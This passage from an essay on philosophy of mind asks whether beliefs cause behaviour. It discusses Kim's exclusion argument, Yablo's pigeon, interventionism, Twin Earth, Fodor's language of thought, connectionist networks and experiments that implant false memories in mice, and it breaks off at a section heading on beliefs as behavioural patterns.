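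Critics object that Kim's reasoning seems to imply that being a gene never causes anything either, since particles are sufficient for everything that genes and rivers do. Bogdan (1989), in *Does Semantics Run the Psyche?*, answers that the particles do the causing but don't explain it, because a gene's effects depend on how its matter is organised. Kim replied that large things can have causal powers of their own. A ten-kilogram table can break a foot, which none of its molecules could do. But a belief and the state that realises it belong to the same brain at the same time, so he thought they still compete as causes.

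### A pigeon that pecks at red

Stephen Yablo (1992) doubted that mental and physical causes compete. He gave the example of Sophie, a pigeon who has learned to peck at red things and nothing else. Sophie sees a scarlet triangle and pecks it. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to make her peck, because everything scarlet is red. If a sufficient cause always excluded others, the triangle's being red would not have caused her to peck.

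That seems backwards, because Sophie would also have pecked at a crimson triangle. Her pecking depended on the triangle being red, and "scarlet" adds a detail that made no difference. "Coloured" would leave out too much, since she wouldn't have pecked at a blue triangle. Yablo concluded that a cause should be proportional to its effect, which means it should include what the effect needed and not much more.

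The same reasoning applies to the host, whose belief is related to his exact brain state as red is to scarlet. Hearing the traveller say "three" put his brain into a particular state. If she had texted him the time instead, his brain would have been in a slightly different state, but he would still have left by two. If he had come to believe that she wasn't flying at all, he would have stayed at home.

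James Woodward, who had defended folk psychology with Horgan in 1985, later developed a general account of causation called interventionism. Roughly, X causes Y if changing X would change Y while everything that could affect Y by another route stays fixed. A barometer falls before a storm, but pushing its needle down by hand doesn't bring on bad weather, so the needle's position doesn't cause the storm. Woodward calls a change to X an intervention if any effect it has on Y comes only through X.

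Woodward (2008), in *Mental Causation and Neural Mechanisms*, applied this account to Kim's problem, and Christian List and Peter Menzies did the same a year later. On List and Menzies's version, a belief can exclude the brain state that realises it as a cause of behaviour, the reverse of what Kim expected. If small changes in the brain state would leave the behaviour as it was, the belief, rather than the brain state, makes the difference. Raatikainen (2010), in *Causation, exclusion, and the special sciences*, also argues that a mental state can be causally relevant when the physical state that realises it isn't.

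Whether the host's exact brain state made a difference depends on what would have happened if he had not been in it. It made no difference if he would have been in a neighbouring state that realised the same belief, but it did if he would have had no such belief at all. Woodward (2014), in *Intervening in the Exclusion Argument*, disagrees with Menzies about the role proportionality should play in an account of causation, and traces some of their differences to how each understands "would have" sentences like these. Shapiro, in *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion*, thinks that interventionism is the right answer to Kim, but that Woodward, List and Menzies were wrong to bring in multiple realizability.

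Michael Baumgartner raised a more basic objection in 2010. Testing whether a belief affects behaviour is supposed to require holding other possible causes fixed, including the brain state. But nobody can change what the host believes without changing something in his brain. If the test requires holding the brain state fixed, no belief can pass it, and interventionism leads to Kim's conclusion.

Woodward's *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011) defends a version of the account on which a property can be a cause even though it depends on a distinct realiser. This seems right, because we would never apply the stricter test, which changes the property while holding its realiser fixed, elsewhere. To test whether a warm room softens candles, we don't raise the temperature while keeping every air molecule at its old speed, because the molecules' motion isn't a separate route from the heater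 to the candle.

Kim's supporters can object that this changes what "cause" means. They think a cause produces its effect, as a push does, and the scarlet surface reflected the light that reached Sophie's eye. Gebharter (2024) lists adopting a more exact notion of causation as one way to block the exclusion argument, so the dispute is partly about which notion to use. Realism about beliefs may require only that beliefs make a difference to behaviour, just as making a difference was enough for realism about Mendel's genes.

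### Twin Earth

The pigeon example supports the claim that beliefs cause behaviour more strongly than the claim that their contents do. The triangle's red colour is on its surface, where it can affect the pigeon's eye, but what a belief is about may be far from the believer.

In 1975 Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps has a complicated chemical formula other than H₂O, which he abbreviated as XYZ. In 1750, before anybody on either planet knew the chemistry, an Earthman and his double on Twin Earth could have been alike in every internal respect that matters. (Human bodies are mostly water, so the doubles can't be quite identical, but philosophers usually ignore this.) Yet Putnam held that the Earthman's word "water" referred to H₂O and his double's referred to XYZ. Others extended this to thoughts. They argued that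 if the Earthman believes that water puts out fires, his double has a different belief, which is about XYZ.

Externalism is the view that the content of a belief depends partly on the believer's surroundings. Tyler Burge argued in 1979 that it can depend on other people too. In his example, a man with a pain in his thigh tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread there. He is wrong, because arthritis is by definition a disease of the joints. If he had grown up with the same body and the same private history, but among people who used "arthritis" for a wider range of complaints, he would have said the same words without making that mistake. Burge concluded that the man would then have had a different belief.

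If externalism is true, the content of a belief seems to play no part in causing behaviour. The Earthman and his double both reach for a bucket when they see a fire. Their beliefs differ in content, but their arms move in the same way, so the difference in content does not affect the movement.

Stich argued for a conclusion of this kind in 1978. He held that a psychological theory should treat exact physical replicas alike, because where a replica came from doesn't affect its behaviour. If a perfect replica took the host's place on Wednesday night, he would still drive to the airport on Thursday, though he has never met the traveller and it is doubtful that his thoughts are about her. Since replicas can differ in what they believe, Stich thought that believing something was the wrong sort of property for explaining behaviour. As Horowitz puts it, Stich's claim is that nothing is both semantically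 evaluable and a cause of behaviour.

One reply is that the host and his replica do different things, because the host keeps a promise and the replica never made one. Stich answered in 1983 with the example of an industrial robot performing its millionth weld. An identical new robot could make the same weld, but it wouldn't be that robot's millionth. No theory of how the robot works should have to explain that difference, because the description "its millionth weld" combines a fact about what the robot is doing with a fact about its past. "Keeping a promise" may combine the two in the same way.

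Fodor tried to keep both content and its causal role. In *Psychosemantics* he argued that a science should classify things by their causal powers. Such a classification can include properties that depend on a thing's surroundings. Whether a body is a planet, for example, depends on what it orbits and affects how it moves. But suppose we call every particle in the universe an H-particle whenever a certain coin is heads up. If we turn the coin over, the particles stop being H-particles, but they behave just as they did before. Fodor thought that the difference between H₂O thoughts and XYZ thoughts likewise has no effect on their causal powers. He proposed that doubles share a "narrow" content, which psychologists should use to explain behaviour. Burge disagreed, and Horowitz reports that Fodor later came to think Burge's view was closer to the truth than his own.

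Bogdan doubts that content alone would be enough to cause behaviour, even without Twin Earth. We hear many things in a conversation and act on the ones that are new and important to us. The host writes down the arrival time when the traveller first mentions it, but writes nothing when she repeats it, although the content is the same. Bogdan infers that mental causation is rarely just semantic. That is true, but content can still make a difference to behaviour, just as striking a match makes a difference even though the match also needs oxygen to light.

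### Posłajko's double and Horowitz's reply

Posłajko has an argument like Stich's that is meant to work even if content depends on nothing outside the thinker. He says that whatever gave a person his concepts must lie in his past. Suppose a faked study persuades a man that coffee is dangerous, and he pours his cup away. A double could have the same present internal state but beliefs with different contents, because he acquired his concepts differently. If the double saw the faked study, he would pour his cup away too. The study can change only each man's present state, since nothing can change how he got his concepts. Posłajko concludes that the present state causes the action and that the belief, which includes part of the past, does not.

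Horowitz thinks this conclusion depends on a choice of words. He and Posłajko agree that internal states cause what people do. They also agree, for the sake of argument, that something outside the present state fixes its content and that the content isn't causally relevant. They disagree only about whether to call the internal state a belief. We could say that beliefs are internal states which we sort by reference to other things, in which case beliefs cause actions. Or we could follow Posłajko and count those other things as part of the belief, in which case beliefs don't cause actions. Horowitz says no hidden fact could settle which is correct.

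An example of Davidson's supports him. A sunburn is a burn caused by the sun. If a lamp did exactly the same damage to the skin, it wouldn't be a sunburn. Although we classify sunburns by their cause, they still hurt and keep people awake.

But the sunburn doesn't keep anyone awake because it came from the sun, and whether a belief causes behaviour because of its content isn't just a question of wording either. Posłajko says that philosophers debate the reality of beliefs because they want to know whether any state both has propositional content and causes behaviour. By Horowitz's first way of speaking, some states do. A realist of Fodor's kind also needs the state to cause behaviour because of its content, since the soprano's note has a meaning and breaks the glass, but not because of what it means. Horowitz has conceded that content doesn't play this role.

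Horowitz may have conceded too much. Twin Earth holds a man's internal state fixed and varies what his beliefs are about. But when we explain why the host left by two, we compare him with how he would have been if he had thought the plane landed at four, not with somebody on another planet. His internal state would then have differed along with the content of his belief, and he would have left an hour later.

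Posłajko can answer that the internal change alone caused the behaviour. Woodward's answer to Baumgartner helps less here. The speed of the molecules in a room fixes the temperature, so the temperature can't differ while the speeds stay the same. But if externalism is true, the host's internal state doesn't fix the content of his belief, because a double could have the same state and a different belief. When the content differs but the internal state doesn't, the behaviour stays the same. By the standard of the pigeon example, being about H₂O is like being scarlet, a detail that the behaviour didn't depend on. The better candidate for a proportional cause is what the doubles have in common, perhaps something like the thought that the clear stuff in the bucket puts out fires. That still looks a good deal like a content, though it is a little less specific than the one we ordinarily report.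 People who live on the same planet and speak the same language seldom have reason to notice the difference.

Dretske thought that the past could help to explain behaviour in another way. A drop in temperature turns on a furnace because an electrician once wired the thermostat to it. The drop triggers the furnace, and the electrician's work explains why it triggers the furnace rather than something else. Dretske argued that learning wires the brain in a similar way. An internal state comes to control a movement because it used to indicate something in the world, so what it indicated helps to explain why it now causes that movement. On this view, the facts that determine content lie in the past, as Posłajko says, but they still help to explain behaviour. Buckner, in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, objects that theories like Dretske's have trouble giving states definite contents while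 allowing them to misrepresent, and he proposes a theory that doesn't ground content in history. If he is right, Posłajko's premise about the past is false.

### The sign in the window

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gives a case where meaning seems obviously to affect behaviour. A "Free Lunch" sign in a New York restaurant window will draw a crowd. The same sign in Tokyo will draw fewer people, because fewer passers-by can read it. Changing the sign's colour or typeface affects the size of the crowd less than changing what readers understand it to mean. Dennett says that anyone who finds such a predictive pattern has found a causal power, which ordinary experiments can test by varying one thing at a time. He blames philosophers' doubts on "pinched notions of causality" taken from a few examples in physics and chemistry.

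The sign works like Sophie's triangle. A Japanese translation would share none of its shapes but could still fill a restaurant in Tokyo. The sign's marks mean what they do because of how English speakers have used those words, so the example also shows that a meaning can depend on facts outside the sign and still make a difference.

But those outside facts affect the crowd through the readers, who learned English and are standing in the street, whereas the chemistry of the water on Twin Earth isn't part of the causal chain from anyone's brain to his arm. And the sign fills the restaurant only because people read it and come to believe that lunch is free, so we can ask the same question about their beliefs that we asked about the host's. Robinson (1995), in *Mild realism, causation, and folk psychology*, finds Dennett's very brief discussion of causation by beliefs unsatisfying, although he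 also thinks we lack sufficient reason to accept that beliefs are internal causes.

### Experiments that change intentions

The correlation between intending to exercise and exercising could arise because fit people are more likely to intend to exercise and also find it easier. To apply Woodward's test, someone has to change people's intentions and see whether they exercise more or less as a result.

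*Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined the results of 47 experimental tests in which researchers randomly assigned people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions or to a comparison group, and later measured what both groups did. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. If the scores follow a bell curve, the typical treated person scored higher than about 75% of the comparison group on intentions and about 64% on behaviour. Intentions had less effect when people lacked control over the behaviour and when circumstances favoured forming habits.

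Webb and Sheeran concluded that intentions control behaviour much less than the questionnaire studies had suggested, but on another reading of their averages, the experimental effect is no smaller than the one in questionnaire studies of exercise. The change in behaviour was a little over half as large as the change in intention, so a treatment that raised intentions by one standard deviation might be expected to raise behaviour by about 0.55 standard deviations. In the exercise studies, the correlation was 0.41, so people one standard deviation apart in intention differed by about 0.41 standard deviations in behaviour.

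This comparison assumes that the treatments worked only by changing intentions, which is also what Woodward requires of an intervention. Some of them probably worked in other ways too. A course that persuades people to exercise may also teach them how, or introduce them to others who will expect to see them at the gym. Some of the 0.36 effect on behaviour could then have had causes other than the change in intentions. The experiments are good evidence that such treatments change behaviour, but weaker evidence that they do so by changing intentions.

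A persuader usually controls only the content of the message. Someone writing a leaflet about exercise doesn't know which of her readers' brain cells it will affect, or whether any two readers will respond with the same ones. She chooses what the leaflet says, and expects it to affect how much they run rather than how often they floss. She would expect a Welsh translation to work on Welsh readers. The leaflet must change something physical in each reader, so it doesn't change only the content of their beliefs, but no physical description she has would have told her what to write.

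### False memories in mice

Neuroscientists have the opposite kind of control. They can act on chosen cells directly, but can only infer what the cells' activity represents.

In *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, Steve Ramirez and colleagues (2013) made mice afraid of a place where nothing bad had happened to them. The hippocampus is a part of the brain that mammals need for remembering places. The researchers altered the mice so that hippocampal cells active during a chosen period would make a protein that responds to light. Each mouse then explored a harmless box, which marked the cells active there. Later, in a different box, the researchers shocked the mouse's feet while shining light into its brain to reactivate the marked cells. When the mouse returned to the first box, it froze, a sign of fear. It didn't show the same fear in a third box. The procedure worked when the marked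 cells were in a region called the dentate gyrus, but not when they were in a neighbouring region called CA1.

The light would have acted on the cells in the same way whatever they represented. But the researchers chose the cells because of their connection with the first box, and could predict from that connection where the mouse would later freeze. Someone who knew which cells had received light, but not what had made them active before, would have had no reason to expect fear in the first box rather than the third. This is some evidence that what the cells represented is relevant in the way that the meaning of Dennett's sign is relevant. It is weaker evidence about beliefs, since the mouse may have frozen because those cells had become connected with fear, without representing any proposition such as that the box is dangerous.

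Nick Robinson and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, changed where mice licked for a reward by activating place cells, which are cells in the hippocampus that become active when an animal is in a particular spot. The mice had learned to lick at one point along a virtual-reality corridor. The researchers identified place cells that were active at that point, then used light to activate a small number of them while the mouse was somewhere else. The mouse tended to lick there, as though it had reached the reward point.

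The mouse's behaviour has two possible explanations. The researchers may have given it a false belief about where it was. A simpler explanation is that, after many rewards, activity in those cells came to trigger licking directly, much as a bell triggered salivation in Pavlov's dogs. A belief about location should affect other behaviour besides licking. If the mouse believed it was at the reward point, it should also turn in the direction that would lead from there to some other place. Testing this would help to distinguish a false belief from a learned reflex.

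Gisella Vetere and colleagues (2019) went further in *Memory Formation in the Absence of Experience*. Particular clusters in the part of a mouse's brain that handles smell respond to particular odours. The researchers stimulated a cluster that responds to acetophenone, which smells sweet, together with a pathway that makes mice avoid things. Afterwards the mice avoided the odour, though they had never smelled it before or suffered anything unpleasant in its presence. Other mice were drawn to the odour after the researchers stimulated the cluster together with a pathway associated with reward.

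These mice are close to a laboratory version of Stich's replica. They had an internal state like a memory of a bad experience with a smell, and they behaved much as if they had had that experience, although they never had. So a state can guide behaviour without the individual history that usually produces it. The state may still have had content, because evolution had already connected the cluster to the odour. On a theory that grounds content in the history of the species, the state could have been about acetophenone from the start.

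None of these experiments changes content without also changing its physical carrier. To do that, somebody would have to move a person to Twin Earth in her sleep and leave her there for years, until her "water" thoughts were about XYZ. Externalists think this could happen without her noticing. By hypothesis, her behaviour wouldn't reveal the change either, so no experiment on her behaviour could show that this part of the content affects what she does.

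### Using beliefs as tools

Ian Hacking argued in *Representing and Intervening* (1983) that the best reason to believe in an unobservable thing is that we can use it. His example was a search for quarks in which physicists changed the electric charge on a small ball of niobium by spraying it with positrons or electrons. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real". This view is called entity realism because it supports belief in electrons without requiring any particular theory of electrons to be true. It could suit someone who thinks beliefs are real but doubts folk psychology.

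Hacking's condition is stricter than the slogan suggests. Experimenting on a thing needn't commit anyone to its existence, since the experiment may show that it isn't there. Hacking thinks we should believe in a thing when we understand its effects well enough to use it to investigate something else. Ramirez and colleagues were investigating memory itself, so it isn't clear that their experiment meets this condition. The treatments in Webb and Sheeran's review try to change behaviour by changing intentions, which is closer to what Hacking wanted, but their effect is so modest that they are a weak tool.

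Medical researchers treat patients' beliefs as causes that they have to control when testing a drug. In a typical trial, half the patients get the drug and half get a dummy pill that looks the same. The researchers know that people who think they have taken a painkiller often feel better for that reason alone. They want both groups to have the same beliefs about what they have swallowed, so that any remaining difference in pain is due to the drug. If patients guess from the side effects which pill they have been given, the results may be unreliable.

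This looks like a good case for the reality of beliefs by Hacking's standard, but the standard may be too easy to meet. A ship's crew move ballast from the deck to the hold to lower her centre of gravity, so that she can carry sail in a strong wind. Many arrangements of ballast would give the same centre of gravity and keep her equally steady, so the centre of gravity is also like Sophie's red. Yet the crew can change it only by moving the ballast, and it doesn't push or pull on the ship. A realist who wants beliefs to be more than something like a centre of gravity has to say something about what they are made of.

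## Beliefs as sentence-like representations in the brain

Fodor thought that beliefs are sentences in the brain. On the view he set out in 1975, the host believes that the plane lands at three because his brain contains a sentence with that meaning and uses it the way it uses beliefs. The sentence is in a language of thought, also called Mentalese, rather than in English, and the brain stores it in cells roughly as a book stores English sentences in ink. Fodor means this so literally, Klempner notes, that someone with a good enough scanner and enough knowledge of psychology could point to part of a man's brain and truthfully say, "That's his belief that snow is white."

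Aydede, in *Language of Thought Hypothesis*, states the view more exactly. Each attitude A, such as believing or wanting, has its own relation R, such that for any person S and proposition P:

S has attitude A to P if and only if S stands in R to a mental representation #P#, and #P# means that P.

When the attitude is belief, philosophers say that the representation is in the "belief box", and desires have their own box. The belief box stands for everything the brain does with the sentences it treats as beliefs, such as drawing conclusions from them, rather than for a place in the brain.

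Fodor also held that these sentences have parts, that their meaning depends on the parts and how they are arranged, and that thinking responds to the arrangement. Aydede mentions a rival view on which a belief has no parts. If John believes that Brutus killed Caesar and that the Romans loved Brutus, then on this view the name "Brutus" appears in the descriptions of both beliefs by chance, as "cat" does in "catalogue".

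### From a telephone call to the car

The host's decision to leave by two shows how the account is supposed to work. The sentences below are in capitals and have an invented grammar, since nobody knows what Mentalese looks like.

1. The host hears the traveller say "three". His hearing and his knowledge of English produce the sentence LANDS(PLANE, THREE), which goes into his belief box.
2. The belief box already contains IF LANDS(PLANE, THREE) THEN ONLY-WAY(LEAVE-BY-TWO, MEET-HER). A mechanism detects that the part between IF and THEN has the same shape as the new sentence, and copies the part after THEN into the belief box.
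3. His desire box contains MEET-HER. Another mechanism searches for a belief of the form ONLY-WAY(x, y) in which y has the same shape as something in the desire box. It finds the belief from step 2 and copies x, which is LEAVE-BY-TWO, into a box for intentions.
4. Shortly before two on Thursday, the intention sets off the systems that get him out of the house and into the car.

These mechanisms respond only to the shapes of the sentences, but if the two beliefs used in step 2 are true, the resulting belief must be true as well. Logicians had already found rules that guarantee this and are based only on the shapes of formulas, and Alan Turing had described machines that could follow such rules. Fodor proposed that brains do something similar. The meaning of the host's belief can then affect what he does, because differences in meaning usually go with differences in shape. (An exception is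 a man and his double on Twin Earth, who have sentences of the same shape about different liquids.) Horowitz accepts that the sentences have shapes but denies that they have meanings.

Step 3 depends on MEET-HER being both a desire and part of a belief. If the belief had no parts, the host's brain would need a special connection from this belief and this desire to this action, and another for each other thing he might want.

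The account doesn't explain how the host finds the right sentences among the many thousands he must have. He would stay at home if he heard that the airport had closed, but no rule about shapes determines which of his other beliefs he checks before he sets off. Fodor himself came to see this as a serious problem for computational theories of thinking.

### John loves Mary

Fodor's main argument for the language of thought begins with ordinary language. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", because people who know a language understand its words and how to combine them. Someone who had only memorized whole sentences from a phrase book could understand one without the other. Fodor calls the connection between such abilities systematicity, and he thinks thought has it too. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can think that Mary loves John, so he concludes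 that thoughts must also have parts that can be rearranged.

Fodor's older argument was that people can think infinitely many different thoughts. A critic can answer that people are finite and would eventually run out. The argument from systematicity avoids this objection because it requires only two thoughts. But it still relies on the lack of another good explanation, and Fodor says he gets this step "for free for want of an alternative account". Klempner agrees that thought is systematic but doesn't think this requires a language of thought, because she finds it entirely consistent with an approach like Dennett's, which ties belief to how people are disposed to behave.

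Even if thoughts have parts that can be rearranged, they need not be sentences. The symbols on a map that shows the church north of the pub could also be used to show the pub north of the church. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023) defend the language of thought in *The best game in town*, but they accept that maps arguably have this kind of structure, so they put less weight on systematicity than Fodor did.

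During the 1980s, many psychologists began to model thinking with connectionist networks, which are made of simple units that excite or inhibit one another. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn objected in 1988 that such networks don't explain systematicity, because someone could build a network that represented John loving Mary but not Mary loving John as easily as one that represented both. If a network avoided this problem by using sentence-like symbols, it would only show how a brain could run a language of thought.

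Paul Smolensky replied with networks that combine patterns of activity by multiplication. Suppose the pattern for John is (1, 2), for Mary (3, 1), for the role of lover (1, 1) and for the role of loved one (1, −1). To represent John as the lover, the network multiplies each number in his pattern by each number in the role's pattern, which gives 1, 1, 2, 2. Mary as the loved one gives 3, −3, 1, −1. Adding the two results gives 4, −2, 3, 1, which represents John loving Mary. Swapping their roles gives 4, 2, 3, −1, which represents Mary loving John.

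John's pattern doesn't appear anywhere in 4, −2, 3, 1. But if we add the first two numbers together and then the last two, we get 2 and 4, which is John's pattern doubled, so the network can still recover who the lover is. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that a part can't cause anything if it isn't present when the whole is. This objection seems hasty, since other units in the network could do that addition and respond differently to John and Mary. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues object more narrowly that such networks simulate combining parts but don't preserve the parts themselves. Smolensky acknowledged something similar. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* (Egan 1995) quotes him as saying that the patterns for coffee in a cup, coffee in a jar and coffee with sugar are not identical, but share a family resemblance.

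For years critics could add that real networks did badly when they had to recombine what they had learned. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported in *Nature* that they had trained a standard network on a long series of small invented languages, to give it practice in working out how new words combine. Given another invented language, it did about as well as people and made some of the same mistakes, but it failed when the answers had to be longer than those it had practised on. In 2025 Tim Woydt and colleagues argued that this success depended on a very narrow kind of training, and that no network had yet learned to combine ideas as people do. That year Florian Redhardt and colleagues found that simply using larger networks and more data could produce this kind of generalisation, as long as the training examples covered enough of the possible combinations. When a network did generalise,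 they could identify the parts of a task from its internal activity with a simple calculation.

That last finding suggests that Fodor was right to expect systematic thinkers to represent the parts of what they think about, but a network can apparently do this without anyone giving it separate symbols or rules for handling them.

### Sixteen propositions about animals

Fodor's theory requires beliefs to be separate items in the brain. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs, requires this too. They said it is committed to "propositional modularity", which means that beliefs are separate from one another, have meanings, and individually cause behaviour and other beliefs. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car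 keys are in the refrigerator.

Their other example is Inspector Clouseau. A butler tells him that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, either of which would be enough for him to conclude that the butler is lying, and he does. According to common sense, there is a fact about whether Clouseau relied on the hotel, the train or both, even if he can't remember.

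To show how a mind could lack such facts, Ramsey and colleagues built a small network with sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They coded each proposition as a string of sixteen ones and zeros, with eight digits for the animal and eight for what it has, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. Each hidden unit adds up the signals from the input units, weighted by connection strength, and sends its own signal to the output unit. A standard learning procedure adjusted the connections until the network's output was above 0.9 for each of ten true propositions and below 0.1 for each of six false ones, such as "Fish have legs". The network then correctly classified two propositions that were not in its training set, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

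If every unit connects to all the units in the next layer, 73 adjustable numbers store all the network's information. None of them stores the proposition that dogs have fur. Each answer depends on many of the numbers, which also affect many other answers. So when the network classifies "Cats have legs" as true, it makes no sense to ask whether it used "Dogs have legs" to get there, whereas we can ask whether Clouseau relied on his belief about the hotel.

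Ramsey and colleagues then trained a second network on the same sixteen propositions plus "Fish have eggs". It differed from the first in many places throughout, not just by one added piece. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, and any number of others could too, but these networks have nothing in common that a connectionist could describe. For a connectionist, then, those who believe that dogs have fur would not form a natural kind.

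They considered several places where the beliefs might be. When someone gives the network "Dogs have fur", its hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and this pattern could be the belief. But the pattern lasts only while the network is processing the sentence, whereas most of us have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials and seldom think about it. The network's disposition to produce the pattern does last, but they argued that it can't be separated from the network's other dispositions, so it can't be active on one occasion and idle on another. They conceded that finding a hidden code in the network, with a separate entry for each proposition, would seriously undermine their argument.

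They concluded that if the best account of human memory is a network of this kind, there are no beliefs. They didn't claim that human memory is such a network. Their network needed retraining to take in a new proposition, while people can learn where the car keys are, for example, from being told once. They expected some opponents to argue instead that because people have beliefs, human memory isn't a network of this kind.

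### What folk psychology leaves open

Egan accepts more of this argument than most defenders of folk psychology. She agrees that folk psychology is a theory about the inner causes of behaviour, and that it treats beliefs as separate causes. But she denies that it includes any claim about how the brain realises them. She thinks Ramsey and colleagues show that no separate part of their network represents a given proposition, then assume that the representation of that proposition causes nothing. This doesn't follow, because something spread over many parts of a system can still be a cause.

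Egan's example is the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. She thinks biochemists are unlikely to have any use for a category covering exactly the molecules that make up the gene, but the gene still causes the disease. A gene can be a single thing for a geneticist and an arbitrary collection of molecules for a biochemist. Similarly, the host's belief could be a single thing for anyone explaining his journey and a scattered collection of connections for someone studying his brain. Egan also cites a simple network, described by Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel, that stores its information in a distributed way but can gain or lose a single representation.

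The way people use folk psychology supports Egan. By about age six, children can competently explain other people's behavior by what they believe and want, and there is no evidence that these children have views about how the brain stores beliefs. Adults often agree about what someone believes without having any idea what a belief is made of. Egan says they wouldn't care if it were "some sort of mysterious soulstuff", and Sellars's Jones could have said the same.

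Egan argues that folk psychology could be false even though it requires so little. She imagines a robot that behaves exactly like a person because Martian scientists control its limbs and voice from a distance. We could predict the robot's behaviour by attributing beliefs to it, but it would have none, or at least none that caused its behaviour. Folk psychology would be false if most people turned out to be like this, but discoveries about how the brain stores information do not threaten it.

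Bogdan also denies that common sense is committed to any particular design of the mind, but he thinks this is a problem for intentional realists as well as eliminativists. Both positions, in his view, depend on taking folk psychology to be a theory of the mind's inner design. If it isn't one, eliminativists can't use networks to refute it, and Fodor can't use a language of thought to vindicate it.

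Clouseau's case is harder for Egan than Henry's. The gene example shows that a scattered thing can be a cause, but Clouseau has two beliefs that would each have led him to the same conclusion, and Egan has to explain what makes it true that he used one rather than the other. Asking what he would have concluded without the belief about the hotel doesn't help, because the belief about the train would have led him to the same conclusion. Egan suggests that a belief in use might correspond to a network's current pattern of activity, while the network's connections account for the beliefs it holds but isn't using. This could work for a network that goes through a series of patterns before reaching a conclusion. If a pattern for the closed hotel occurred and led to the conclusion, and no pattern for the train occurred, Clouseau relied on the belief about the hotel. The small network in the example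 can't do this because it answers each question in a single pass, but not all networks have that limitation.

### Evidence for structure

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues argue that experiments now support the language of thought much better than they did in 1975. They list six properties that make a system of representation language-like:

- It has separate parts, so that it can lose a thing's colour and keep its shape.
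- The parts stay the same whatever role they fill, as "John" does in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John".
- It applies predicates to subjects, as in "Mary is tall".
- It has logical symbols such as "not", "or" and "if".
- It supports automatic inference.
- It represents abstract categories, such as bottles of any shape or colour.

They allow that a language of thought might lack some of these properties, which makes their hypothesis hard to refute with any one result. But they predict that the properties will tend to occur together, and look for this in vision, in infants and animals, and in the quick, unreflective judgements of adults.

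Benedek Kurdi and Yarrow Dunham studied judgements of the last kind in 2021. They told participants that if they saw a green circle, they could conclude that someone called Ibbonif was trustworthy, and if they saw a purple pentagon, that he was malicious. Participants then saw one of the shapes, said what they thought of Ibbonif, and took an implicit association test, which uses people's speed at sorting words to detect attitudes they may not report. Their implicit attitudes depended on which shape they had seen. Many psychologists have taken such attitudes to be mere associations, but in that case participants should have been neutral, since they had read Ibbonif's name with one good word and one bad one.

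In a variation, participants saw a shape from which nothing followed about Ibbonif. Those who had made a logical mistake on a separate control question changed their implicit attitudes as though the conclusion did follow, while those who had avoided the mistake didn't change theirs. This is difficult to explain by association alone, because everyone had read the same words. But all the participants were adults reading English, so they could have got the structure from the sentences they read. The experiment doesn't show that people would think this way without a public language.

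Experiments with animals avoid that problem. In an older test, a researcher hides a reward in one of two cups and shows that one of them is empty. Many animals, and children as young as two, then choose the other cup. They may be reasoning "A or B; not A; therefore B". But they may just treat A and B as two separate possibilities and drop A when it turns out to be empty. In 2016, Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey therefore used two pairs of cups, hid one reward in each pair, and showed that one cup was empty. A child who only rules out the empty cup has no reason to prefer any of the other three, while a child who reasons "A or B" knows that there is a reward in the empty cup's partner. Three-year-olds and five-year-olds succeeded, but children of two and a half did not. In a modified version that Irene Pepperberg and colleagues ran in 2019, a grey parrot called Griffin chose the right cup on nearly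 every trial, when guessing would have been right a third of the time.

Griffin's success shows that he treated the cups in each pair as connected, but it is weaker evidence that he has a symbol for "or". He would have chosen just as well if he had started by giving each cup an even chance of holding a nut, then become certain of one cup when its partner turned out to be empty. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues acknowledge that Carey herself doubts their richer interpretation of such results. They think the younger children may fail because the task overloads their memory. That is possible, but it means they count success as evidence for logical symbols without counting failure as much evidence against them.

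They also compare people with artificial networks, mostly ones for recognising images, which did worse than language-like models at tasks such as finding the odd shape in a group. They do not claim that no network could do better. The comparisons date from 2022 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of what networks can do now.

Several commentators accepted the evidence but disputed what it supports. Chalmers, in *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*, separates the claim that thought uses structured representations from the claim that thinking is computation on symbols. He opposes only the claim about symbols, and says that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues defend the claim about structure. Smolensky's networks show why the difference matters. The numbers 4, −2, 3, 1 have structure, since we can recover the lover and the loved one from them, but the network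 need never copy a symbol from one box to another, whereas the host's brain does on Fodor's account. Hartshorne and his co-authors agree that language-like representations are "part of the best game in town", but think that nobody can understand them independently of the other approaches, including neural networks.

### From structured representations to beliefs

Much of this evidence concerns representations other than beliefs. When people follow several moving objects on a screen, their visual systems keep a record of each one, which psychologists call an object file. If two objects come too close together, a feature stored for one can end up in the file for the other. This suggests that the files have separable parts, as Quilty-Dunn and colleagues need to show. But the visual system uses an object file to track something in view, whereas the host has to remember a landing time for days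 and use it to answer his wife, plan his route and decide when to leave. A brain could have sentence-like files for objects and store landing times in some other way.

Kurdi and Dunham's experiment comes closer, because participants drew a conclusion about a person that affected a response they weren't deliberately controlling. If that conclusion is a belief, some beliefs have effects that depend on logical structure. Fodor's hypothesis is considerably stronger. Taken strictly, Aydede's formula requires a separate representation for everything a person believes.

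That can't be right as it stands. The host believes that the plane won't land on his roof, that it won't land at seventeen minutes past three, and that it weighs more than his car. He has probably never thought about any of these, and he has countless other beliefs like them. Egan points out that defenders of the language of thought usually say the brain stores only core beliefs as sentences, and that having any other belief means being disposed to think or act in certain ways. She adds that they haven't explained how these other beliefs enter into reasoning when they are needed. So even a follower of Fodor ends up agreeing with dispositionalists about most of what the host believes.

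## Beliefs as patterns in behaviour

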